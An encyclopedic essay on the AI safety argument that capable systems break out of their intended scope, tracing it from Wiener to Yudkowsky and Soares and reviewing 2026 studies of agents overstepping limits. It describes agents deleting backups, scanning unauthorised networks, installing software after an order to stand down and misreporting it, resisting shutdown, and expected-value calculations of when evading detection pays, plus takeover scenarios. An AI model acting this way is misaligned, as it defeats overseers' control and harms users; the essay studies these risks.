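# The argument that powerful AI will break out of its intended scope to serve its objective

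## The argument and the ideas behind it

The breakout argument is an argument in AI safety that a capable AI system, given an objective and limits on how to pursue it, will act outside those limits whenever that serves the objective better. The idea goes back to 1960, and researchers worked out most of it before any machine could act this way.

Suppose a company has a weekly sales report that takes two hours to run. Staff ask an AI agent, a program that can run commands on a computer as well as write text, to make it faster. They restrict the agent to one rented server and one folder of code, and they will judge the result only by how many minutes the report takes. The agent's best rewrite of the code cuts the time to forty minutes. But a settings file on the server contains a password, left there by mistake, for the company's main computing cluster, where the report would take three minutes.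 If the agent picks whatever action gives the shortest time, it will log in to the cluster.

### The terms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defines an agent in *If We Succeed* (2022) as an entity that perceives and acts. The definition covers thermostats and corporations as well as robots, so an agent need not have a mind. An agent's objective is what its choices aim at. A programmer may have written it down, training may have produced it, or a user may have typed it in as a task. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. In the example, a short running time is the final goal and access to the cluster is an instrumental one.

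The intended scope is the range of actions, resources and effects that a system's makers or users meant it to stay within. In this example, it is one server and one folder. Breakout is action outside that scope, taken because it serves the objective, so an agent that landed on the cluster through a typing error would be out of scope but would not have broken out.

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they optimise a system for a score that approximates it, called a proxy reward. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, gives an example from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted a system that won races, but they rewarded it for points. It learned to steer in circles that kept earning points, and did not win the race. A system can also learn the wrong objective from a sound reward. In another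 experiment from the survey, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped, but it kept picking them up in places that had no monsters. The breakout argument concerns the objective a system actually pursues, which may differ from both the one its designers wanted and the one they rewarded.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

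- P1: The system chooses actions by how well they serve its objective.
- P2: For most objectives, some action outside the intended scope serves the objective better than any action inside it.
- P3: The objective does not itself rule such actions out.
- P4: The system can find such an action and carry it out.
- Conclusion: The system breaks out.

Given P1, the system ranks the actions open to it by its objective. P2 means that an out-of-scope action ranks highest, P3 means that no penalty in the objective lowers its rank, and P4 means that the system can take that action.

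Any of the four premises can fail in the sales report example. P1 fails if the agent copies the habits of careful engineers and never ranks its options by running time. P2 fails if leaving the scope is expected to do worse than staying within it. For example, if a login to the cluster sets off an alarm nine times in ten, and the alarm ends the job, leaving the report at two hours, the expected running time after a login is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 3, or about 108 minutes, so the forty-minute rewrite is better. P3 fails if the staff add a penalty of a thousand minutes for touching any other machine. P4 fails if the agent does not recognise the string of characters as a password, or if the cluster also requires a hardware key.

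P2 covers only most objectives, so the conclusion about any single system is that it will probably break out, since its objective might be one of the exceptions. P2 and P3 also overlap, because no out-of-scope action can serve an objective that penalises all such actions heavily enough. They are still worth separating because P2 depends on facts about the world, such as what stray passwords, spare machines and alarms exist, while P3 depends on what the designers managed to get into the objective.

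Read strictly, P1 is a stronger claim than its plain wording suggests, because it describes a rational maximiser, an agent that always picks the available action with the highest expected value by its own objective. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, point out that humans do not obviously behave like this, so human-level general intelligence does not require it. Defenders of the strict reading rely on coherence arguments, which purport to show that any other kind of agent incurs avoidable losses. A looser reading may be enough, though, because an agent that usually follows its objective could still log in to the cluster when the gain is thirty-seven minutes.

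### An option on a list

None of the four premises involves anger, ambition or a wish to be free. The agent might plan by listing candidate actions, such as rewriting the slowest loop, storing last week's totals or logging in to the cluster. It then estimates the minutes for each and chooses the lowest. Logging in is just another entry on the list, and nothing marks it as an escape. The argument does not apply to a program that only forecasts how long each version of the report would take, because such a program does not choose between them.

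Critics have often objected that AI would lack malice. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, held that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied that the instinct is unnecessary. A machine that pursues an objective has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it will fail at the objective if someone switches it off. Russell is right about instincts, but his reply depends on P1, and a critic who concedes the point about instincts can still dispute that premise.

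"Breakout" is not a fixed term, and related terms do not quite match it. "Escape" usually means that a program gets out of a computer system meant to contain it. Bales and colleagues write of "power-seeking", but an agent can seek power within its scope, such as by asking for a bigger budget, or break out while gaining little or no power, such as by reading a file of test answers. "Loss of control" describes people's situation rather than what the machine does. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* uses that phrase, and also defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The agent on the cluster has broken out, but it is not rogue by that definition.

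### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* gave that field its name, argued against the belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them and so must always remain under human control. Checkers programs of the day could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction. Wiener worried about machines that carry out their purpose literally and work too fast for anyone to step in. A bottle factory set to maximize productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games may pursue a win on points even if the country is lost, if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener concluded that people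 who cannot intervene in time must make sure beforehand that the machine has the purpose they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

This is an early form of P3. Wiener's factory makes bottles for too long, but it does so in the building where the owner wanted them made, and it doesn't resist anyone.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro supplied the missing step. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, used the example of a powerful robot built to play chess, about as harmless a goal as any. He argued that unless its makers design it very carefully, the robot will resist being unplugged, break into other machines,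 copy itself and steal resources to serve that goal. This is the full form of P2, and it applies even if nobody has given the system a foolish goal.

The lecture also contains an early argument against the obvious fixes. Omohundro argued that if a machine stands to gain from rewriting its own code, it will treat operating-system barriers around the code as "problems to solve". If its makers give it a revulsion against changing that code, it may build other agents to do the forbidden computation. The qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" is therefore less reassuring than it appears, at least for a system as powerful as the one Omohundro had in mind.

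Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the reasoning to the claim that if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing no chess, then the player should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this, but that some members of lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed. The sentence is hard to fault as advice to a chess player, but it assumes P1, that a machine engineers actually build will follow the advice. P1 is a more promising target for critics than the advice itself.

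In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the reasoning into two theses. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It answers the objection that a machine clever enough to break out would be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have replied that the thesis holds only if intelligence is skill at choosing how to reach a goal. A richer intelligence, they argue, would also reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues are unpersuaded, because some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

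Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is the main support for P2. It is the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but we would not usually say they have a drive to do so.

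Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits, but its behaviour changes as soon as it expects to get more digits by destroying them. This makes such a system hard to test, because a long record of good conduct inside its scope may show only that staying there has served its goal so far. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gathered these ideas and, as Burden et al. recount, brought them to a much wider public.

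In the 2019 book *Human Compatible* and related articles, Russell shifted the blame from some future superintelligence to the way engineers define AI now. In what Russell calls the standard model, people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* podcast, Russell compared this with asking a person to fetch coffee. The person knows not to kill anyone, empty a bank account or trudge 300 miles across a desert to get it. A machine in the standard model is given the request without any of these limits. People leave the limits out because they have never had to state them to other people, which is a good explanation of why P3 so often holds.

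The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program able to subvert human society to achieve its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that the program might well understand this and still cause the trouble, because the people who set its goals had not included avoiding it. Today's language models weaken part of Russell's picture, since they have clearly absorbed many unspoken limits from human writing, including those in the coffee example. But a system can represent a limit accurately without having it in its objective, and P3 concerns only the objective. Russell proposes to replace the standard model with machines that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them.

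Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed the account of where the objective comes from. Their 2025 book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They hold that P1 results from training, because if people train a mind to succeed, "it is being trained to want". *Learning to Want*, on the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, explains wanting as behaviour that reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, with no emotion implied. A chess engine that protects its queen and lays traps "wants" to win in this sense.

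Wiener and Russell pictured people putting the wrong purpose into a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody puts the purpose in. Engineers grow a system by adjusting billions of numbers, and they don't choose the goals that result, much as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced a taste for ice cream. If they are right, P3 is harder to avoid, because there is no line in the program where a designer could add the limits. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer to pause it and try out clever test cases. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it is less reassuring as a reply to the worry, because a test helps only if it includes the situation that matters. The system that collected shields, for example, looked sensible until someone removed the monsters.

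### Breakout, takeover and extinction

The title of that book is a far stronger claim than the conclusion of P1 to P4. When the agent logs in to the cluster, the harm to the company is small, mainly a larger computing bill. Takeover would mean that AI systems had gained enough power that people could no longer overrule them, and extinction would mean that everyone had died. All four premises can be true without either happening. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents left their test environments, were near the low end of this range of harm.

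The step from breakout to takeover needs a further premise, that the objective is best served by vast power rather than by slightly more than the scope allows. The agent with the sales report has only three minutes left to save, so vast power would gain it little. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which lays out the case for extinction and the objections to it, notes that behaviour can be goal-directed and useful without being zealous. Horses, for example, pursue goals only weakly, and are probably more valuable than they would be if they relentlessly optimised for something.

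The argument also depends on the premise that AI systems could succeed in gaining power. Bales and colleagues say they might do so through superior ability, through large numbers of cheap copies, or because people hand power over. AI Impacts counters that their opponents would be people equipped with the best available technology, including other AI systems, and that intelligence is only one of the things that help in gaining power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus reads the same story as a list of places where tighter security might have stopped Sable. The argument also requires that people keep building and deploying such systems despite the danger. Bales and colleagues find this plausible because companies compete with each other, as do governments, and because a system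 may appear safe until its release.

A system in power might leave people alive, so the conclusion that humanity would go extinct also requires that the system's objective gives too little weight to people's survival and that its projects use up what they live on. Soares said in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about people, people tend to die "as a side effect".

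Corporations are a useful test of how far this argument holds. Bengio describes them as a familiar kind of misaligned entity. Society wants them to produce useful goods without causing harm, but gives them the proxy goal of making a profit within the law, and some pollute and pay the fine when that is cheaper than complying. This looks much like breakout. Yet corporations have not wiped out humanity, and AI Impacts asks why an argument that seems to apply to them should be trusted about AI. Bengio answers that AI systems could be smarter than the largest corporations and could act without people to carry out their decisions.

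## What counts as a system's intended scope, and as breaking out of it

The "scope" of an AI system can mean four things, including the rules it faces and the barriers it faces. Breaking a rule doesn't always involve getting past a barrier. For example, a factory that pollutes and pays the fine has broken a rule, but no barrier stood in its way.

### Four meanings of scope

Scope can mean a technical barrier that stops an action from working, such as a password check, a firewall or a sandbox (a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it). It can mean an explicit instruction, such as an order to use one server and one folder. It can also mean an unstated intention. For example, staff who ask an agent to produce a sales report faster want it to keep last year's sales records, but they never tell it so, and deleting the records might save time. Finally,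 scope can mean the domain of the objective, which is the set of actions and outcomes to which the objective assigns any value. A chess program's objective, for example, covers only positions on a board.

One act can respect some of these limits and breach others.

| Act | Technical barrier | Explicit instruction | Unstated intention | Domain of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in to the cluster with the stray password | Respected, since the password is valid | Breached | Breached | Inside, since running time counts on any machine |
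| An agent asked to tidy a folder deletes the only backup of some passwords | None | None | Breached | Inside |
| A hired security tester gets past the client's firewall | Breached | Respected | Respected | Inside |
| A chess program uses so much memory that the computer closes other programs | None | None | Breached | Outside |

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four AI coding tools the tidying task, and three deleted the backup. They also measured how much it helps to state the limit, using 76 pairs of tasks whose prompts differed only in whether they included a block of text setting out what the user consented to. The tool Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, never overstepped with that block and overstepped 17.1% of the time without it. Two other models each overstepped 3.9% of the time with the block, and 21.1% and 15.8% without it. In a larger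 set of tasks that also varied in several other ways, the gap for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Agents also overstep limits that they could have inferred from the request. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete and finds that it has already deleted some. The agent was able to delete them, but the user had not given it permission. The researchers built a test environment that made forbidden actions possible, so that they could see whether agents would refrain from them. They ran four models on 286 tasks in several configurations, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

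An AI system can also go out of scope just by reading information. The user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) scripted a day of 18 actions by an assistant, seven of which went beyond the user's goals. In one of those seven, the assistant looked through the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

In the breakout argument, a system's scope is fundamentally what its makers and users intended. Barriers help enforce that intention, and instructions help communicate it. The hired tester therefore stayed within scope even though it broke through a firewall, while the agent on the cluster left its scope even though it used a valid password. Unstated intentions have unclear limits, which is one reason for the complaint that breakout is too vague to model.

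### Can a chess program leave the board?

Whether the argument applies to a system depends on the domain of the system's objective. Omohundro argued that a carelessly designed chess robot would break into other machines. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, replies that this is impossible by definition. It argues that a chess program searches among moves and that its goal has meaning only within that search, so a strategy that involves the outside world cannot serve the goal.

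This is right about ordinary chess programs. Every option such a program considers is a legal move, and it has no way to represent breaking into another machine. But Omohundro's robot can foresee that someone will unplug it, and its plans can include actions on other computers, so its objective gives a value to events off the board. Russell makes a similar distinction between artificial environments, such as a simulated Go board, and the real world.

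An agent that can type commands into a computer resembles Omohundro's robot in the actions it can take, but its objective is harder to identify. Suppose training rewards a system for solving maths problems, and it can only think during training. It might learn the objective of solving problems by thinking, or of solving them by any means, and its behaviour in training would fit both equally well. If it learned the narrower objective, a chance to take over a faster computer would have no value to it, even if it understood the option perfectly. An engineer can settle such a question about a chess program by reading the code. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a language model, so critics who say its objective stays "on the board" may be right, but their claim is not true by definition.

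### Three tests for breakout

An action is breakout if it passes three tests.

- Limit: the action went beyond what the system's makers or users meant it to do.
- Information: the system had information, at the time, that this was a limit.
- Objective: the system took the action because it served the objective.

The information test narrows the earlier definition. If nobody told a system about a limit, and nothing in its surroundings indicated one, the obvious remedy is to tell it. The breakout argument is worrying because it describes systems for which telling is not enough. The chess program that uses up the computer's memory fails this test. Its search might improve once the computer has closed other programs, and training might even reinforce a style of search that causes this, but the program contains no information about other programs or about anyone's wish to keep them running.

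*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a related distinction between "misalignment", in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and "mistakes", in which it causes harm without realising it. Investigators can look up which messages a system received, but they can't easily determine what it knew.

The tests also do not depend on whether overstepping causes harm. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks, where the two tasks in each pair differed in whether overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting only harmful cases would therefore miss much behaviour that is otherwise similar.

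The objective test depends on why the agent acted. An agent asked to speed up a report might delete a neighbouring folder out of a tidying habit it learned from human work. To apply the test, one has to ask whether the agent would have done the same thing if doing so had not served its objective.

### What the tests exclude

The boat that circled for points hacked its reward, but under the limit test it did not break out of its scope. Its designers did not want the result, but the boat achieved it by steering around the course, which they had allowed it to do. If it had edited the file that stored its score, it would have both hacked its reward and broken out.

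*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as keeping robust capabilities while pursuing an undesired goal. The system that kept picking up shields had this fault, yet it never left its virtual world. Goal misgeneralisation explains where a system's objective came from. It may well lead to breakout, but a system can have a misgeneralised objective without crossing a limit.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that in real settings a wrong goal often makes a system perform badly, so an observer may not be able to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. This is a problem for the objective test, because an unskilled system can also end up outside its scope.

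A misunderstanding usually fails the information test. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, distinguishes misunderstanding a task from understanding it but carrying it out badly, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. An agent that takes "the old server" to mean the wrong machine has misunderstood. An execution error, such as the typing error that puts an agent on the cluster, fails the objective test.

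Misuse by a person is harder to tell apart from breakout. Suppose an employee orders the agent to log in to the cluster, knowing that the company forbids it. The agent crosses a limit, it may have read the company's rules, and the login serves the task. This is still misuse, because the login is the task itself and a person chose it. In breakout, the system arrives at the crossing as a means to something else. It is also misuse when attackers hide instructions in a web page or a file, though agents overstep without such instructions too. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found an overstepping rate of 17.6% when the agent met malicious instructions and 23.5% when it met only ordinary pressures.

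### The penetration-testing study

In penetration testing, hired testers attack a client's computers to find weaknesses. Their job is to break through barriers, but only on machines the client has agreed to, so breaking through a barrier is not the same as going out of scope.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 testers and matched them by experience into 20 pairs. One tester in each pair, chosen at random, could use a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running in Claude Code. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, with the same authorised scope. The researchers counted each operation against an unauthorised machine and each scan of an unauthorised subnet (a block of addresses on a network) as one overreach.

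Of the 20 testers with the model, 15 overreached at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Testers with the model overreached 505 times in total, and those without it 8 times, although four testers accounted for 87% of the 505. Testers with the model also got further into the network. Thirteen of them found weaknesses on internal machines, compared with three of those without it, so more of them had an opportunity to overreach. But this deeper access can't explain all the overreach, because the researchers also ran the model without a human tester, and it overreached 73 times without gaining a foothold on any internal machine.

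The totals include both crossings the model started itself and crossings a tester steered it into, so the individual runs are more useful for applying the tests. In one run, the tester asked the model to check its connection to two authorised subnets. The model found another subnet, which the scope excluded, and tested it without being told to. This passes the limit test, and it passes the information test if the model still had access to the scope it was given at the start. It is less clear whether it passes the objective test. The model may have tested the extra subnet because more machines meant more chances to find a weakness, which was its task. But human testers also routinely scan whatever they find, and a model trained on their writing could have copied the habit.

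In another run, the model explicitly refused to test networks outside the scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run. The refusal shows that the model had the information about its scope at that point, but not that it still had it hours later. In the survey that accompanied the experiment, one tester reported that models may lose their limits when software compresses a long conversation to save space, and may also fail to follow limits that are still there. Only the second kind of failure could be breakout.

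A third tester chose an out-of-scope network from a list of options the model had proposed. The model treated the choice as authorisation, and when it later recognised that the network was missing from the original scope, it carried on because of the earlier approval. The tester shares the blame, since an approval is some evidence that a limit has changed. But it is weak evidence when the model suggested the action and the person who approved it did not set the limit.

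### The agent that took "continue" as permission

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs a single incident at a university laboratory from system logs, messages, configuration files and a later inspection of the damage. Cuadros built and ran the system. Its main agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run any command its account allowed. One of the agent's written guidelines was to ask first about anything it was uncertain of, but another was to "be resourceful before asking", and none covered installing software.

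The agent had recommended installing a developer tool immediately. A second AI agent, which reviewed its work, objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the order. Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to the laboratory's technical problems. The head of the laboratory replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn.

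The first attempt stalled at a prompt asking for confirmation. The agent ran the command again with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the 17 that the laboratory already used. The agent then installed a package for the whole system and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the computer blocked. About twelve minutes after the thread arrived, the head of the laboratory told the agent to stop, and it did.

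The installation crossed a limit the agent had acknowledged, and it plausibly served the instruction to solve problems. The dispute is over whether the agent knew the limit still applied. If it took "continue" as a new decision, it had some reason to think the limit was gone, and the incident is a misunderstanding. But the agent mentioned approval and left no time for anyone to refuse it, which counts against an innocent reading.

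The agent's own accounts do not settle the matter. Its first report to the reviewing agent described a failed installation that needed a missing component. In a later structured interview, it said the tool's benefits had seemed to cancel the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga treat the interview as a story generated after the fact, and say a single case cannot establish how often such failures happen or what caused this one.

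Examining more cases could help. An agent that merely misreads ambiguous messages should sometimes stop when it was allowed to continue and sometimes continue when it should have stopped. If nearly all its errors favour finishing the task, the objective may be affecting how it interprets permission. But a general bias toward action would produce the same pattern, so the evidence would be suggestive at best.

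### A real system mistaken for a simulation

In an invented case, a company enters an agent in a security exercise, tells it to attack only the practice machines, and awards it 10 points for each one it takes over. A faulty network setting lets the agent reach the booking server of a real clinic. The server holds thousands of plausible patient records, but the agent writes in its working notes that exercise designers like to make practice machines look real, and takes over the server.

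The agent made a mistake if we judge it by its notes, but it meets the information test for breakout if we judge it by the information it had, which included the instruction and some strong signs that the clinic was real. The information test is the better standard, because an agent judged by its notes could escape the charge of breakout by reaching a convenient conclusion. However, the test is unfair if the signs were faint.

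The agent's belief about whether the server is real affects its choice only if its objective includes the limit. Suppose the objective contains a penalty of 100 points for attacking a real system, and the agent assigns probability *p* to the server being simulated. Attacking is then worth 10 − 100(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.9. At *p* = 0.95 the agent expects to gain 5 points, so it attacks. P3, the premise that the objective does not rule such actions out, is false of this agent, yet it still crosses the limit. Without the penalty, it would attack whatever *p* was. So if an agent reliably stops once it is certain that a system is real, its objective probably includes the limit, and the error is in its estimate of *p*.

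Training might cause that fault. If every system the agent met in training was simulated, the conclusion "this is a simulation" was always correct and never penalized. Researchers could test whether the points also raise the agent's estimate that the server is simulated by showing it the same server in an exercise where taking it over earns nothing. If the agent's notes now describe the server as real, the earlier belief depended on the reward, and the case for calling the attack breakout is much stronger. The same question applies to the incidents of July and August 2026, in which AI agents left laboratories' test environments.

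### Crossings that the objective explains

Only crossings that pass the objective test support the breakout argument, so the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured is not a rate of breakout. Like Qu and colleagues, they designed their tasks so that an agent could finish without overstepping, though overstepping might have saved effort. Among the 24 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, those that finished more tasks did not overstep more often. Many of the crossings may have come from habit, excessive helpfulness or a poor guess about what the user wanted.

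Which remedies will work depends on why an agent oversteps. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense if many of the agents were unsure of their limits. But an agent that has concluded a forbidden action is its best option has a reason not to ask if it expects the user to refuse.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving an agent two versions of a task that differ only in whether crossing a limit improves the result. If the agent crosses the limit in 30 of 100 runs when it helps and in 19 of 100 when it doesn't, the objective accounts for about 11 of the 30. If it crosses 30 times in both versions, the agent has a serious problem with limits, but not the one the breakout argument describes.

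## Why leaving the scope could help with almost any goal

P2 is the premise that for most objectives, some out-of-scope action works best. It rests mainly on instrumental convergence, the idea that things like survival and resources help with almost any goal. But something useful may not be worth the risk of getting it, and much of the dispute over P2 is about that risk.

### Which goals converge, and why

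Omohundro's original list of drives includes self-improvement, self-protection, guarding one's goals against change, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies them to a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Because its goal gives no negative weight to murder, the robot may even kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It has a reason to improve its search method early, since a better method helps in every later game. It also has a reason to rob banks, since it could use the money for chess books and tutors.

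Bostrom's list has five goals, and his paper also describes circumstances in which an agent might not pursue them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not be worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | A copy with the same goal can carry on instead |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with a different goal would not work on the present one | Others will make a valuable deal only if the agent changes its goal |
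| Better reasoning and knowledge | The agent makes fewer mistakes in choosing its actions | It can get reliable expert advice, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computing time are useful in almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to acquire |

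Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of a creature with little further use for intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

The thesis is strongest for a superintelligence without rivals. Bostrom argues that such an agent could gather resources from much of the universe by building and launching a single space probe that copies itself. This would take so little effort that even resources of marginal value would be worth having. An agent without such technology may waste the resources it already has by trying to acquire more.

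None of this establishes P2, because an agent can pursue every goal in the table without leaving its scope. For example, if it needs more computing time, it can ask for more or write more efficient code. Instrumental convergence supports P2 only when the agent can get more of what it needs by leaving its scope than by staying within it, after allowing for the risks.

### An AI that needs more computers

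In the standard example, an AI has the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It decides that it has too little computing power and takes over the world's computers. Writers usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, though the LessWrong wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* names him only as a possible source. In that entry's version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

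A more modest version shows when leaving the scope would help. Suppose an AI has a fixed computing budget and cares only about whether it finds a proof. If it stays within the budget, it succeeds with probability 0.60. If it also uses outside computers, it succeeds with probability 0.80, unless its operators catch it and shut it down, in which case it fails. If *d* is the probability that they catch it, leaving succeeds with probability 0.80(1 − *d*), which is greater than 0.60 only if *d* is below 0.25. For example, leaving succeeds with probability 0.72 if *d* is 0.10, but only 0.48 if *d* is 0.40.

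Now suppose that the AI has a 0.999 probability of succeeding within its budget, and that using outside computers would make success certain. Leaving is worth 1 − *d*, so it is better than staying only if *d* is below 0.001. In general, if the probability of success is *p* inside the scope and *q* outside it, leaving is better only when *d* is less than 1 − *p*/*q*.

This threshold stays above zero as long as leaving helps at all. That matters to those who worry about breakout because a more capable AI should be better at avoiding detection, so it might bring *d* below even a very low threshold. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI whose final goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each check would help less than the one before, but the AI would keep going as long as no other action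 had a higher expected utility.

Crawford (2023), in an essay on the blog Roots of Progress, argues that such examples show how much has to go wrong before an innocuous goal leads to dangerous power-seeking, since only extreme optimisation pressure could have that effect. A paperclip maker does not need to check its paperclips over and over, and nobody has an economic reason to build a machine that would use up a star to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. He says people will want to build systems that understand return on investment.

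Bostrom and Crawford disagree less about the logic than they might seem to. Bostrom's claim about the 32 paperclips applies only "if there were no relevant cost" to the AI. In the second version of the Riemann example, if using outside computers had a cost to the AI equal to 0.002 of a proof, the AI would do better to stay within its scope even if nobody could catch it. This holds only if the AI bears the cost itself. A company that builds a paperclip factory counts the price of its own computers, but stolen computers may cost the AI nothing. Considering return on investment would deter the AI from theft only if its objective includes the victim's losses or if theft is likely to bring a penalty.

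Crawford also discusses an OpenAI experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek in a virtual world with movable boxes and ramps. Some researchers saw a risk of power-seeking because the agents learned to take control of these objects. Crawford points out that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them to climb over walls. The agents took resources in response to opponents, so the experiment does not show that an agent with a harmless goal and no opponents would do the same. He concedes that a more intelligent agent might plan many steps ahead. He also wrote three years before AI agents left their test environments in 2026.

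### Trying the permitted way first

The calculation so far assumes that the AI chooses once, at the start, which makes detection look like a better deterrent than it is. Suppose instead that the AI uses up its own budget first and leaves its scope only if it has found no proof. It finds one within its budget with probability 0.60. Outside computers would let it succeed in half of the remaining cases, raising the total to 0.80 if it were never detected. With a probability of detection *d*, this plan succeeds with probability 0.60 + 0.20(1 − *d*), which is more than 0.60 unless detection is certain. Even at *d* = 0.90, leaving raises the probability of success slightly, to 0.62. If the AI cares only about the proof, it loses nothing by trying, because it has already failed at everything within its scope.

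The same reasoning applies when the AI has a 0.999 probability of succeeding inside its scope, but it then has a reason to leave in only one run in a thousand. How often leaving would help depends on how often the AI fails inside its scope. By this reasoning, engineers should worry most about tasks that are very hard or impossible to complete within the rules.

This plan works only if the AI can tell that it has failed. The AI with the paperclips cannot, because it is unsure whether it has already succeeded. It also risks losing its paperclips, because people who catch it taking over a laboratory to check them might destroy them.

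### The proof of November 2026

An AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the world's computers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

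This tests one assumption in the old story, that a proof would take far more computing power than the AI's makers would willingly supply. That assumption was wrong for the Riemann hypothesis, so the story no longer works as a forecast about that problem, though it can still illustrate the reasoning behind P2.

The proof does not show whether an AI short of computers would take more, because Claude may have had all it could use. Anthropic has enormous computing resources, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of them the work used. If outside computers would have added nothing, P2 was false in this case, and even a ruthless maximiser would have kept to the computers it was given.

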